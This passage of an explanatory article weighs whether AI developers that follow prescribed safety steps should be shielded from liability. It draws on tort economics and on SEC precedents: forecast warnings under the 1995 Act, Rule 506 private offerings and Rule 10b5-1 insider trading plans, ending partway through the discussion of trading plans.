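# Process safe harbours for AI developers: should following prescribed safety steps protect against liability?

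## What a process safe harbour is

A process safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a party from liability because it followed prescribed steps, whatever harm followed. Liability mostly means the duty to compensate people one has injured, though it can also mean penalties owed to the state. American law has used such rules for decades, for instance to protect companies that publish financial forecasts and executives who sell shares in their own firms. Lawmakers have more recently proposed them for companies that develop artificial intelligence. A typical proposal would shield a developer that tested its model before release, documented the results, monitored the model in use and submitted to outside review. ("Safe harbour" also names legal protection for outside researchers who test AI models, which is a different idea.)

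Process safe harbours appeal to lawmakers partly because nobody can list the outcomes that a general-purpose AI model should be required to meet. An outcome standard judges a party by what its product or conduct did and ignores the steps it took. For example, a car's brakes must stop it within a given distance. But people use general-purpose models in ways the developer never considered, and the same account of how a toxin works may help a medical student and a poisoner. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies this problem in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, whose performance rules for high-risk systems rest on accuracy, robustness and consistency. Those measures suit an image classifier, which an assessor can check against a labelled test set, but they fit poorly with an AI agent, which carries out open-ended tasks on a user's behalf with no right answer fixed beforehand.

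Under a process safe harbour, lawmakers specify the steps a developer should follow. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) lists several options. Developers could document a model's intended uses and behaviours, the computing power behind it and the procedures for shutting it down, and could report serious incidents promptly. An official can check all of this without knowing which risks will turn out to matter. The EU AI Act shows the weakness of this approach. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), most duties under the Act are duties of care that firms discharge through internal governance, so the user of a system guarantees that monitoring exists but not that harm will be avoided.

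A process rule becomes a safe harbour only when following it changes the result of a claim against the firm. Under the EU AI Act, a developer that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the Act. This helps the developer with regulators, but it is not by itself a defence when an injured person sues for damages.

### Negligence, strict liability and recklessness

Without a safe harbour, an injured person's claim is usually for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. In California, people are liable for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill", according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill to certify AI models. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it caused however much care it took. In the survey *Liability for Accidents* (2008),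 the Harvard legal economist Shavell describes negligence as the dominant rule and strict liability as one that courts apply mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

Liability for defective products falls somewhere between the two. American courts made it strict in the mid-twentieth century because injured customers struggled to prove what had gone wrong inside a factory. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts how the doctrine has since moved back towards negligence, at least for claims about a product's design or warnings. The claimant must now show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. Liability for manufacturing defects remains strict, and the article presents that as a workable model for AI.

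Recklessness, which is worse than negligence, means knowing of a serious and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway, so liability depends on what a developer knew as well as what it did. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that a developer could answer a charge of recklessness by showing that it had followed an industry standard, such as a future one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Records of safety work can help show this, but they can also hurt the developer, because a test report that describes a danger is good evidence that the developer knew about it.

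Economists compare these rules by how much care each one induces. Shavell's formula for the social cost of a risky activity is x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident does. The best level of care minimises this sum. A strictly liable firm chooses that level because it pays for both the care and the harm. A firm under negligence law also chooses it if courts require exactly that level of care, because the firm must pay for the harm if it takes less care, and taking more would not reduce its liability any further.

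Under strict liability, however, a court needs only to observe the harm, while under negligence it must also work out the best level of care and find out what the firm did. A process safe harbour spares the court the hardest part of this work. A legislature, an agency or a private certifier decides beforehand how much care is enough, and the court checks whether the firm took it.

### How strong the protection can be

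The strongest protection is immunity, a complete bar to a claim for damages. A claimant who could prove gross carelessness would still lose.

An affirmative defence defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. The developer must prove in court that it took the prescribed steps, but once it has, carelessness in other respects does not count against it. The easier the proof, the closer the defence is to immunity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described a defence that required only a certificate as "near total immunity".

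Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes a fact, here that the developer took due care, until the other side brings evidence against it. The strength of the developer's protection depends largely on how much evidence the law requires. In California's bill to certify AI models, the wording that replaced the affirmative defence lets a claimant overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court finds contrary to it. That is a low bar, and a statute could set a far higher one.

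The weakest form of safe harbour treats compliance only as evidence of care, which is roughly what courts already do when no statute says otherwise. They tend to treat breaking a safety regulation as strong evidence of negligence, but obeying it as just one fact to weigh. They treat industry custom similarly. In a well-known American case, tugboat owners were held liable for not carrying radio receivers that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried them at the time. *Operational Agency* (2026) extends this reasoning to AI, arguing that once safety logs and risk assessments are available, a developer has a duty to act on them, whatever its competitors do. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, told the committee that a firm needs no new statute to argue in court that it met its duty by following a good standard.

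Some schemes reduce only penalties, not damages, and others reduce both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, uses "safe harbor" to mean immunity or reduced penalties for a firm that finds its own violations through systematic auditing, discloses them promptly and corrects them. This differs from the usual safe harbour, which protects firms with a clean record.

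The committee gives two reasons for opposing the strong forms. Immunity leaves injured people to bear losses that were not their fault, and it removes a firm's reason to keep looking for danger once it is certified, which leads to what the committee calls a "check-the-box" approach. The objection about compensation holds however good the prescribed steps are, but the one about incentives depends on how demanding they are and how well the existing law was working.

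### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could cause an accident costing other people $100m. The developer can choose among four levels of care. The last three columns of the table give the developer's own expected cost (its spending on care plus the damages it can expect to pay) under three legal regimes.

| Level of care | Spending on care | Chance of accident | Total cost to society | Firm's cost: vague negligence law | Firm's cost: safe harbour at level 3 | Firm's cost: safe harbour at level 2 |
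|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| 2 | $2m | 4% | $6m | $6m | $6m | $2m |
| 3 | $3m | 1% | $4m | $3.8m | $3m | $3m |
| 4 | $3.7m | 0.5% | $4.2m | $3.7m | $3.7m | $3.7m |

Level 3 is best for society. It costs $3m and leaves $1m of expected harm (1% of $100m), for a total of $4m. Moving to level 4 would cost another $0.7m but prevent only $0.5m of expected harm.

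Now suppose that negligence law is vague. After an accident, a court would certainly hold the firm liable at level 1 or 2 and clear it at level 4. At level 3, the firm has done enough, but there is an 80% chance that the court would hold it liable anyway. The firm's expected cost at level 3 is then $3m plus 80% of $1m, or $3.8m. Level 4 costs $3.7m and carries no liability, so the firm chooses it and overspends.

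Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, explain why this happens. They let x stand for how risky the firm's conduct is (so less x means more care), L(x) for the expected harm to others and F(x) for the probability that a court will find the conduct unlawful. At the socially best level x*, the firm's temptation depends on the sign of

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*).

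The left-hand term reflects the chance that the firm will escape liability, which tempts it to take too little care. The right-hand term reflects an effect that older theories of deterrence mostly left out. A little more care makes the accident less costly or less likely, but it also improves the firm's odds of paying nothing, which tempts the firm to take too much care. In the example, moving from level 3 to level 4 prevents $0.5m of harm but cuts expected liability by $0.8m, and the firm responds to the larger figure.

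A safe harbour at level 3 removes the distortion, because the firm now pays $3m there and has no reason to go further. Total cost falls from $4.2m to $4m. The firm is $0.7m better off, but the uncompensated expected harm to people exposed to the model rises from $0.5m to $1m.

A safe harbour at level 2 does much more damage than the vagueness it replaces. The firm stops at level 2, spending $2m and leaving others with $4m of expected harm, for a total cost of $6m. That is $1.8m more than under vague law, whereas a correctly placed harbour would cost $0.2m less. The firm gains $1.7m from the lax harbour but only $0.7m from the correct one, so its lobbyists will probably push for the lax one. Firms may well settle for a less favourable harbour, though. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that large, well-advised corporations will accept less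 favourable rules as long as the rules are clear, because uncertainty costs them more than they can recover by adjusting their behaviour.

Weaker protection does less harm if the prescribed step is badly chosen. The firm in the example overspends only because its chance of liability at level 3 is above 70%, so a presumption that cut that chance from 80% to 60% would keep it at level 3. The same presumption at level 2 would do no harm unless it cut the chance of liability there from 100% to below about 43%. Calfee and Craswell show that courts could also correct the overspending by adjusting damages. If the firm owed $80m after an accident instead of $100m, level 3 would cost it $3.64m and it would choose that level even without a safe harbour, though its victims would not be fully compensated.

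### Where the case for a safe harbour weakens

The firm in the example began by taking too much care, but vague law can also lead firms to take too little. Suppose that courts would hold a level 2 firm liable only one time in five, perhaps because victims could not trace the harm to its model. Level 2 would then cost the firm $2.8m, less than the $3m it would spend to reach a safe harbour at level 3, so it would stay at level 2 despite the offer of protection. Calfee and Craswell find that, in a case where courts are equally likely to err in either direction, firms are most likely to take too little care when the right level of care brings the risk almost to zero. This is awkward for supporters of safe harbours against catastrophic AI risks, because the right level of care presumably does reduce those risks almost to zero.

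A firm that could not pay for the harm is even harder to attract to a safe harbour. If the developer had assets of $15m, an accident could cost it no more than that. Its expected bill at level 1 would be $1.5m, so even the lax harbour, at $2m, would cost it more. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists inability to pay as one of four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and rules that the state imposes beforehand. The others are who knows more about the risk, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. AI developers know more about their models than any official does, which favours liability, but the harm they might do could exceed their assets or spread so thinly that nobody sues, which favours regulation. Lawsuits cost nothing until something goes wrong, but according to estimates in Shavell's later survey, their administrative cost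 is a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

A process safe harbour sets fixed requirements, as a regulation does, but compliance is voluntary. A firm that does not comply faces ordinary liability, so firms with little to fear from that liability have little reason to comply.

Firms also differ in how dangerous they are, and a regulator that cannot observe these differences must set one standard for all of them. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that riskier-than-average firms then take too little care. Shavell's answer is to combine regulation, which sets a minimum, with liability, which leads the more dangerous firms to go beyond it if they have enough assets and are likely enough to be sued. Suppose that a second developer's model could do $400m of harm. Level 4 is the right choice for this developer, at a total cost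 of $5.7m against $7m for level 3. A full safe harbour at level 3 would still keep the developer at level 3, because it removes the liability that would have given the developer a reason to do more. Treating compliance as evidence of care preserves that incentive, but it also leaves some of the old vagueness.

Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards* distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard such as "reasonable care" requires afterwards. Writing a rule takes more work at the start, which is worthwhile when the same situation comes up often. Highway speed limits easily meet that condition, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and they do it differently each time.

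### Who writes the steps

This assumes that somebody can identify the steps that amount to level 3. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classify regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which it intervenes. Technology-based rules prescribe particular equipment or actions. Performance-based rules prescribe results, and so are outcome standards. Management-based rules require the firm to study its own risks and write its own plan for controlling them. Prescribing equipment works when firms are alike and their technology is stable, and prescribing results works when officials can measure results cheaply. Where neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules, because the firm already has information that the regulator would have to spend heavily to obtain. Coglianese and a later co-author, Crum, have applied this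 argument to AI. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) reports their view that AI's varied uses and risks favour active management by developers and users, with regulators able to keep scrutinising it.

American food safety law provides an example of such a rule. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at every stage of production, identify the points where they can control each hazard, set their own limit for each point, monitor it, and record what they did when a reading went over the limit. The government need not approve the plan in advance, but inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples. AI companies follow a similar pattern in their safety frameworks, which are published accounts of how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

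But the firm writes the plan that others will use to judge it. Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most common situation, a firm would profit neither from studying the risk nor from acting on what it found, so the law has to require both. Requiring firms only to carry out their plans can backfire, because it gives them a reason to plan less or to hide the expensive options they found. A developer whose legal protection depended on following its own safety framework would have the same reason to write an undemanding one.

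Evidence that management-based rules work comes mainly from pollution control. Massachusetts required firms to look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals without obliging them to adopt any, and about 80% of the plants in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. A broader study, *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed some 31,000 US manufacturing plants through a period in which 14 states adopted such laws, and found a measurable improvement in environmental performance. Coglianese, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private-Sector Environmental Performance*, warns against overstating the approach, because it does not always change firms' performance much. The evidence is encouraging for compulsory planning but has little bearing on safe harbours, because those states required planning rather than offering protection from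 lawsuits in exchange for it. The researchers could also count toxic releases plant by plant, whereas lawmakers focused on process for AI because its results are hard to measure.

### Gaming, ossification and innovation

Gaming means meeting the terms of a rule while defeating its purpose. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research inside companies, uses the term "symbolic compliance" for firms that adopt the committees, documents and reviews a regulator expects but otherwise carry on as before. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) distinguish a certificate that misdescribes what a firm does from one that describes it accurately but rests on criteria that fail to produce the intended result. Repeated inspection by independent assessors who gather their own evidence can catch a false certificate, but it cannot help when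 a firm has honestly done everything on a list that does not make anyone safer.

Ossification means that the prescribed steps stay fixed while the risks or the best practice change. Cihon and colleagues imagine a rule that requires developers to use a particular dataset because it represents different groups of people well. When a better dataset appears, the rule holds back the developers who follow it. Similarly, in the worked example, a safe harbour at level 3 is right for a model that could do $100m of harm, but the same rule becomes wrong when a successor could do $400m.

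A safe harbour can encourage or discourage innovation. Clear protection makes the cost of a lawsuit easier to predict, which may bring in developers who would otherwise stay out. But a rigid list discourages better solutions, as Cihon and colleagues note, and a developer that invents a safer method may have to perform the old steps as well to keep its protection. Shavell also notes that a firm that escapes liability by taking due care does not pay for the remaining harm, and so engages in too much of the activity. At level 3, with a safe harbour, a release costs the developer $3m and society $4m, so a developer would release a model worth $3.5m to itself and nothing to anyone else.

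## Company forecasts and private share offerings

Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, wrote one safe harbour to help companies speak more freely and another to help them raise money more easily. The first protects companies that publish forecasts, and the second lets companies sell shares without registering the sale with the SEC. Researchers have measured how companies responded to both, so the evidence on innovation is better for these two than for most safe harbours.

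### Forecasts under the 1995 Act

When a company forecasts strong growth and then falls short, its share price usually drops, and investors who bought at the higher price may sue for fraud. Congress thought the threat of these suits was discouraging executives from making forecasts, so it gave them a defence in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The defence covers forward-looking statements, which include projections of revenue and profit, management's plans, and the assumptions behind them.

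The U.S. Code sets out two main routes to protection in a private lawsuit. Under the warning route, a company labels the statement as forward-looking and attaches "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could lead to a different result. Under the knowledge route, a company is protected even without a warning unless the investor proves that whoever made the statement actually knew it was false or misleading. Securities fraud ordinarily extends to recklessness, so this route protects even reckless forecasts. Only the warning route depends on a prescribed step, and it has caused most of the problems.

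The protection applies only to private claims, so the SEC can still sue. A company loses the protection for three years after a court or agency finds that it broke the anti-fraud rules. The protection also does not cover an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time and investors have little history against which to check a forecast. An older judge-made doctrine, "bespeaks caution", fills part of this gap by protecting forecasts that come with adequate warnings. Private companies can use it too, so Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) advises putting warnings in any offering materials. The AI developer Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 90 pages to risk and warns that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The 1995 Act does not protect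 forecasts made in that offering, though the judge-made doctrine might.

Much of the 1995 Act's value to companies is that a judge can compare the forecast with the warning and dismiss the case before discovery, the stage at which a company must hand over its internal documents. Discovery is expensive, and many companies would rather settle than go through it.

### Whether a warning protects a known falsehood

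The statute joins the two routes with "or". Read literally, it protects an executive who knows a forecast is false, as long as the attached warning is good enough. Courts have disagreed since the 1990s about whether to accept that result.

Ivax, a maker of generic drugs, told investors in August 1996 that its unusual difficulties were behind it, and its shares rose. At the end of September it forecast a quarterly loss of $43m. Six weeks later it announced a loss of $179m, of which $104m came from writing down goodwill, an accounting value attached to businesses it had bought. Investors alleged that Ivax had already intended the write-down and had deliberately left it off a published list of factors affecting the quarter. Cox (1999), in *Harris v. Ivax Corporation*, wrote for a federal appeals court that the claim failed because Ivax's warnings were detailed, which made the executives' state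 of mind irrelevant. The warnings did not have to name the risk that eventually came true, because an investor warned of risks of similar significance had enough notice. The court also treated the whole list as forward-looking, although several items described past events. Cox conceded that this might open a loophole for misleading omissions.

In *Harris v. Ivax Corporation* (1999), the SEC supported part of the investors' request for the Eleventh Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the court had wrongly implied that a company's warning could be "meaningful" even if the company knowingly left out a fact far more important than any of the risks it listed. The court's rehearing order left the question open because nobody had raised it when the judges first heard the case.

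Easterbrook (2004), in *Asher v. Baxter International Incorporated*, read the same provision less generously. Baxter, which makes medical products, had forecast revenue growth in the "low teens" for 2002, and its shares fell from $43 to $32 when its second-quarter results disappointed. By then it had closed two plants that investors described as its main source of low-cost dialysis products, and had destroyed several lots of a major product after a sterility failure, at a cost of more than $10m. It kept repeating the forecast with the same warning. Easterbrook agreed that the warning was more than boilerplate and that companies need not foresee what will go wrong. But a company did have to name the main risks it faced when it spoke, and the court could not tell whether Baxter had done so until investors had seen its internal documents, so the case went on to discovery.

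Easterbrook also thought that Congress had given judges a nearly impossible job. If a warning identified every important risk, the forecast would not mislead anyone and the company would not need protection. But an investor misled by a forecast could argue that the warning had missed something. He attributed the law's vagueness to a compromise between legislators who wanted no safe harbour and others who wanted one that required only a reasonable basis for the forecast, with no warning.

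The Act does not require the most useful warning either. Baxter could have published its own estimate of how far growth might differ from its forecast. Easterbrook thought this would have helped investors, but also that a full account of the sterility failure would have helped Baxter's rivals. AI developers can likewise argue that publishing detailed test results would help their rivals, and that publishing some of them would help attackers.

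American Express lost about $180m on high-yield bonds in the first quarter of 2001. It told investors to expect substantially lower losses for the rest of the year, but in July it took a further charge of $826m. The company had warned, in effect, that losses would follow if the high-yield market deteriorated. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York found this warning too vague to be meaningful. American Express still won, because the investors had not alleged facts showing that its executives knew the forecast was false. The judges suggested that Congress clarify whether a company can omit a major risk it knows about and still claim the protection of its warning, but Congress has not done so.

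The literal reading makes it clear to companies whether they are protected, but it allows the most obvious form of gaming, which is to disclose the small risks and hide the large one. Easterbrook's reading makes that harder, but companies may not learn whether they are protected until they have paid for discovery. Some lawyers feared that his reading would destroy the safe harbour. A Paul Weiss lawyer wrote in 2007 that this had not happened, although Easterbrook was still ruling on the Baxter litigation more than three years after the first decision (Easterbrook 2007). An AI law that protected developers for publishing a list of risks would raise the same question if a developer left out a danger that its own tests had found.

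### Boilerplate warnings

The easiest response to an uncertain standard is to warn about everything. Since 2005 the SEC has required companies to discuss their risks in annual reports, whether or not they want the safe harbour. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, Atkins recalled that the commissioners who adopted this requirement expected two or three pages on what most worried management. The discussion is now, on average, one of the longest sections of the report. In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten it by requiring a summary whenever it exceeded 15 pages. Many companies added a summary without shortening the section, and at many large companies it grew. Atkins doubts that the SEC's rule is responsible for the length, since the rule discourages generic risks, and asks whether companies are writing the section to prepare their legal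 defences.

*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) found that judges and SEC reviewers were less likely to criticise risk sections that were longer and more boilerplate. Courts often say that boilerplate gives no protection, but on this evidence it helps the companies that use it.

*Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) gives a more favourable picture of the years before 2005, when companies published risk warnings mainly to qualify for the safe harbour. Companies facing a greater threat of lawsuits named more risks, revised the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. Their warnings also told investors more about how risky the shares were. These differences disappeared once the SEC made warnings compulsory, because companies facing less threat of lawsuits improved theirs. So the safe harbour produced informative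 warnings for a time, at least from the companies that most needed protection. Warnings may have got worse as lawyers learned what judges would accept, though neither study tests that explanation directly.

As a remedy, Atkins has suggested another safe harbour, under which a company would not commit fraud by failing to mention the effects of widely publicised events that were likely to hit most companies. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*, the US Chamber of Commerce supports such a rule. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, objects that investors most need to know how a particular company is exposed to a common risk. A war, for example, may affect every manufacturer but do far more harm to one whose only factory is near the front.

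In a separate decision in September 2025, the SEC stopped blocking public offerings by companies that require shareholders to take their claims to private arbitration. This could reduce the number of cases in which courts interpret the 1995 Act. States can still restrict such requirements, and Delaware has banned them for federal securities claims.

### Whether companies forecast more

Congress wanted companies to publish more forecasts. In the first official assessment, in April 1997, the SEC reported that companies had not used the safe harbour to publish more or better ones, according to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*. Two explanations were that courts had given little guidance on how the protection worked and that companies still feared lawsuits under state law, which the 1995 Act had not changed. Congress moved most securities class actions out of state law in 1998.

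In *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms*, Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) reached a different conclusion by counting forecasts from 523 companies in computer hardware, software and pharmaceuticals, industries that attract many shareholder suits. More of these companies issued sales and earnings forecasts in the first year after the Act than before it, and the average number of forecasts also rose. But the Act applied to nearly all established public companies at once, so its effect is hard to separate from whatever else was affecting technology firms in the late 1990s.

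Lawsuits, however, seem to discourage disclosure. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied companies involved in 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. They found that companies gave investors less information after a suit than before, despite the protections of the 1995 Act. The safe harbour probably did encourage more forecasting, but some companies evidently did not trust it after being sued.

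### Selling shares without registration

A company that sells shares to the American public must normally register the sale with the SEC and publish detailed information about its business. The law exempts sales that do not involve a "public offering", but Congress did not define the term. The Supreme Court said in 1953 that the exemption depended on whether the buyers could fend for themselves. This left companies to guess whether their sales qualified. A company that guesses wrong can be required to refund its buyers, even if it acted honestly.

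The SEC reduced the uncertainty in 1982 with Regulation D. Its most important provision, Rule 506, describes how to sell shares privately without losing the exemption. Under the traditional version, now called Rule 506(b), a company can raise any amount from any number of "accredited investors", plus up to 35 other people who understand investing well enough to judge the risks, but it cannot advertise to the public. An individual is accredited if they have a net worth above $1m, or if they earned more than $200,000 in each of the past two years and can expect to do so again this year. The company only has to reasonably believe that the buyer qualifies, and it usually relies on a questionnaire the buyer fills in.

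The questionnaire is easy to game, because a buyer can lie and the company has little reason to ask further. Nobody routinely checks the answers, so it is hard to measure how often buyers lie.

Regulation D protects companies less than the 1995 Act does. A company that follows Rule 506 does not have to register its offering, but it remains liable if it deceives the buyers. An equivalent rule for AI might excuse a developer from obtaining a licence if it followed certain steps, without limiting an injured person's claim.

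The SEC estimates that companies raised about $1.5tn under Rule 506(b) in 2019, compared with $1.2tn in registered offerings. Alois (2026), in *Robinhood CEO Advocates On Behalf Of Accredited Investor Expansion, Exam*, still puts the Regulation D market in the trillions.

### The dollar thresholds of 1982

The SEC has never raised the $1m and $200,000 thresholds, and prices have more than tripled since it set them in 1982. The SEC estimates that fewer than 2% of American households qualified in 1983 and that 18.5% did in 2022, even though Congress excluded the value of people's homes from the net worth test in 2010.

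The rule ossified in an unusual way, becoming steadily more permissive while its threshold stayed the same. Companies raising money therefore had no reason to complain, and the people it had once kept out of private markets were unlikely to organise against it.

Indexing the thresholds to inflation would have prevented the drift. A related rule limits which clients an investment adviser may charge performance-based fees, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the SEC to adjust that rule's thresholds for inflation every five years (Mondaq, *SEC Issues Notice of Intent to Issue Order*). The net worth threshold for these clients rose from $2.2m to $2.7m in June 2026 (National Law Review, *SEC Raises Threshold for 'Qualified Client' Status, Effective June 29, 2026*, 2026). But Dodd-Frank requires the SEC only to review the accredited investor definition every four years, and its reviews have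 not changed the figures.

Whether the drift did harm is disputed. Those who want to widen access regard a wealth test as arbitrary, since a rich heir may know less about investing than a salaried accountant. The SEC has moved towards their position. In 2020 it allowed holders of some professional licences to qualify as accredited investors, and in a notice from 30 September (SEC, 2026) it asks for comment on adding accountants, financial planners and holders of several other credentials, and on an exam open to anyone aged 18 or over. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets*, reports that the exam would have about 75 questions and cost about $100. The notice does not mention raising the dollar thresholds. The House of Representatives has separately passed the INVEST Act, which would update the definition, but American Action Forum's *The Accredited Investor Definition*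 calls the bill's future uncertain. The SEC's rulemaking agenda also includes wider changes to private offerings, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The SEC's Ambitious Deregulatory Rulemaking Agenda*.

An exam would test an investor's knowledge directly, and inflation would not weaken it. But it would not ensure that the investor could afford to lose the money, which is the other reason for a wealth test.

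### Rule 506(c) and its non-exclusive list

In 2012 Congress told the SEC to let companies advertise private offerings to the public, and the SEC created Rule 506(c) the following year. All buyers under this rule must be accredited, and the company must take "reasonable steps" to verify that they are. The SEC at first proposed not to list acceptable methods, because it worried that companies would treat them as compulsory even if the rule allowed others. Companies and their lawyers asked for more certainty, so the final rule includes a list.

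To verify that an individual buyer is accredited, a company can inspect tax forms for the past two years. It can instead review recent bank statements and a credit report, or obtain written confirmation from a broker, investment adviser, lawyer or accountant. A company that uses a listed method meets the standard unless it knows that the buyer is not accredited. It can also use an unlisted method if it is prepared to defend that method as reasonable.

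A non-exclusive list is attractive in a safe harbour because it gives cautious firms a clear rule to follow and lets more inventive ones try something better without waiting for the regulator. But the SEC's original worry seems to have been justified. When it adopted Rule 506(c) in 2013, it said that a high minimum investment could itself be strong evidence that a buyer was accredited, and companies appear to have made little use of this for over a decade. In March 2025 the SEC's staff specified amounts in a letter to the law firm Latham & Watkins, without changing the legal standard. A company can now generally rely on a minimum investment of $200,000 from an individual, or $1m from a legal entity. The buyer must confirm in writing that it is accredited and that no third party is financing the minimum investment for this purpose, and the company must not know otherwise.

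The shortcut is easier to satisfy than the listed methods, but less reliable. Someone who has just sold a modest house could invest $200,000 without meeting either the income test or the net worth test.

Other staff guidance points towards stricter checks. A company might advertise an offering under Rule 506(c) and then make another under Rule 506(b), which does not permit advertising. If the SEC treated the two as a single offering, the company could lose its exemption because of the advertising. Proskauer expects a new staff interpretation of this situation to tighten verification in practice, and sees opposing inclinations within the agency.

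Companies raised only $66bn under Rule 506(c) in 2019, or about 4% of the Rule 506 total. The burden of verification probably explains part of this, but many companies also know enough wealthy investors already and don't need to advertise.

### Private funding after 1996

Before 1996, a company using Rule 506 could still have to comply with the securities law of each state where it found a buyer. The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 removed most of these state requirements. It also made it easier for private investment funds to raise money from large numbers of wealthy investors.

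Ewens and Farre-Mensa (2020), in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, found that the change increased the supply of private capital to late-stage startups, which could then grow to a size that few private companies had reached before. Fewer startups went public, and those that did were older. They argue that founders gained bargaining power over investors and used it to stay private for longer, and they do not regard the decline in IPOs as a failure of the IPO market.

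This is the strongest evidence from either case that a safe harbour can help innovative companies, but the steps in Rule 506 had existed since 1982. The state law around them changed in 1996, as did the rules for investment funds, and Ewens and Farre-Mensa describe the Act as only one of several causes. The SEC's 1997 report likewise cited state lawsuits as a reason companies were slow to publish forecasts. A federal safe harbour for AI developers might therefore do little for innovation if state liability remained, and overriding state law would give up much more than the safe harbour alone.

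The harm to the public is also in dispute. The number of companies listed on American stock markets fell from more than 8,000 in 1996 to roughly 4,000 in 2024. Atkins wants to reverse the decline with simpler disclosure rules and fewer shareholder lawsuits. Critics reply that companies stay private because the private markets are lightly regulated, and that relaxing the rules for public companies will not bring them back. If the critics are right, Rule 506 helped startups raise money partly by letting them avoid the disclosures that outsiders would have used to judge them.

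## Executives' pre-arranged share sales

In 2000 the SEC created another process safe harbour, for executives who want to sell shares in their own companies. It is the best-measured case of people gaming a safe harbour, because shares have a public price every trading day and researchers can check whether executives who used it tended to sell just before the price fell.

Insider trading means buying or selling a company's shares while knowing something important about it that the public does not. An executive who sells before bad news comes out avoids a loss, and whoever bought the shares bears it. According to *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform* (Honigsberg and Jackson, 2026), neither Congress nor the SEC had defined the offence when the SEC began work on Rule 10b5-1. Courts had developed it case by case from a general ban on securities fraud. According to *Are Pre-planned Insider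 Sales Strategically Timed?* (Sen, 2008), some courts held people liable for trading while they possessed inside information, while others required proof that they had used it.

Rule 10b5-1 adopted the stricter view, under which trading while aware of inside information is enough for liability. Executives receive much of their pay in shares and options and reasonably want to sell some, but the rule made this difficult because a chief executive nearly always knows something that investors do not. Most companies also forbid insiders to trade during "blackout" periods before quarterly results.

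The rule therefore includes an affirmative defence. An executive who has no inside information can write a plan for future sales, and a broker can carry it out even if the executive later learns something important. The plan must set the number of shares, the prices and the dates, or give a formula for them, or leave the decisions to somebody without inside information. The executive must adopt the plan in good faith and not influence the sales afterwards. Under a simple plan, a broker might sell 10,000 shares on the first trading day of every month.

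Under the 1995 rule on forecasts, some courts protect a company that knew its forecast was false. Rule 10b5-1, by contrast, has never protected an executive who knew the bad news when adopting a trading plan. But it is much harder to prove what an executive knew on a particular day than to check that a written plan exists.

### How executives could game a plan

The original rule required no wait between adopting a plan and selling. An executive could learn on Monday that a major customer was leaving, adopt a plan on Tuesday and sell on Wednesday. This was illegal, but the written plan looked the same as a legitimate one.

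A plan could also consist of a single sale, although the SEC had expected executives to set up regular programmes. Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gaming the System* that a single-sale plan is economically the same as an ordinary order to a broker to sell at a certain price or on a certain date.

Executives could cancel a plan at any time, even because of inside information. Insider trading law punishes trades, and a cancelled sale is not a trade. The SEC's staff confirmed in guidance that this was allowed. Larcker and colleagues give the example of a drug company executive who plans to sell shares shortly before the company announces the results of a trial. If the executive learns that the trial has succeeded, they cancel the sale and sell later at a higher price. If it has failed, they let the sale go ahead. The executive did not know the result when adopting the plan,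 but gets the better price either way.

An executive with overlapping plans, one to sell in March and another in June, could cancel whichever looked worse as the dates approached. Sen notes that repeated cancellations could cast doubt on the executive's good faith and so endanger the defence for sales already made. Executives can also influence when their company publishes news, and might hold back a bad announcement until a planned sale has gone through.

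Outsiders had little chance of noticing any of this. Executives had to report every sale within two business days, but they did not have to say whether it was part of a plan. They had to give a plan's adoption date only on a separate form for sales of restricted shares. Between 2016 and 2019, filers submitted 99% of these forms on paper, and the SEC kept the paper forms in a reading room for 90 days before destroying them.

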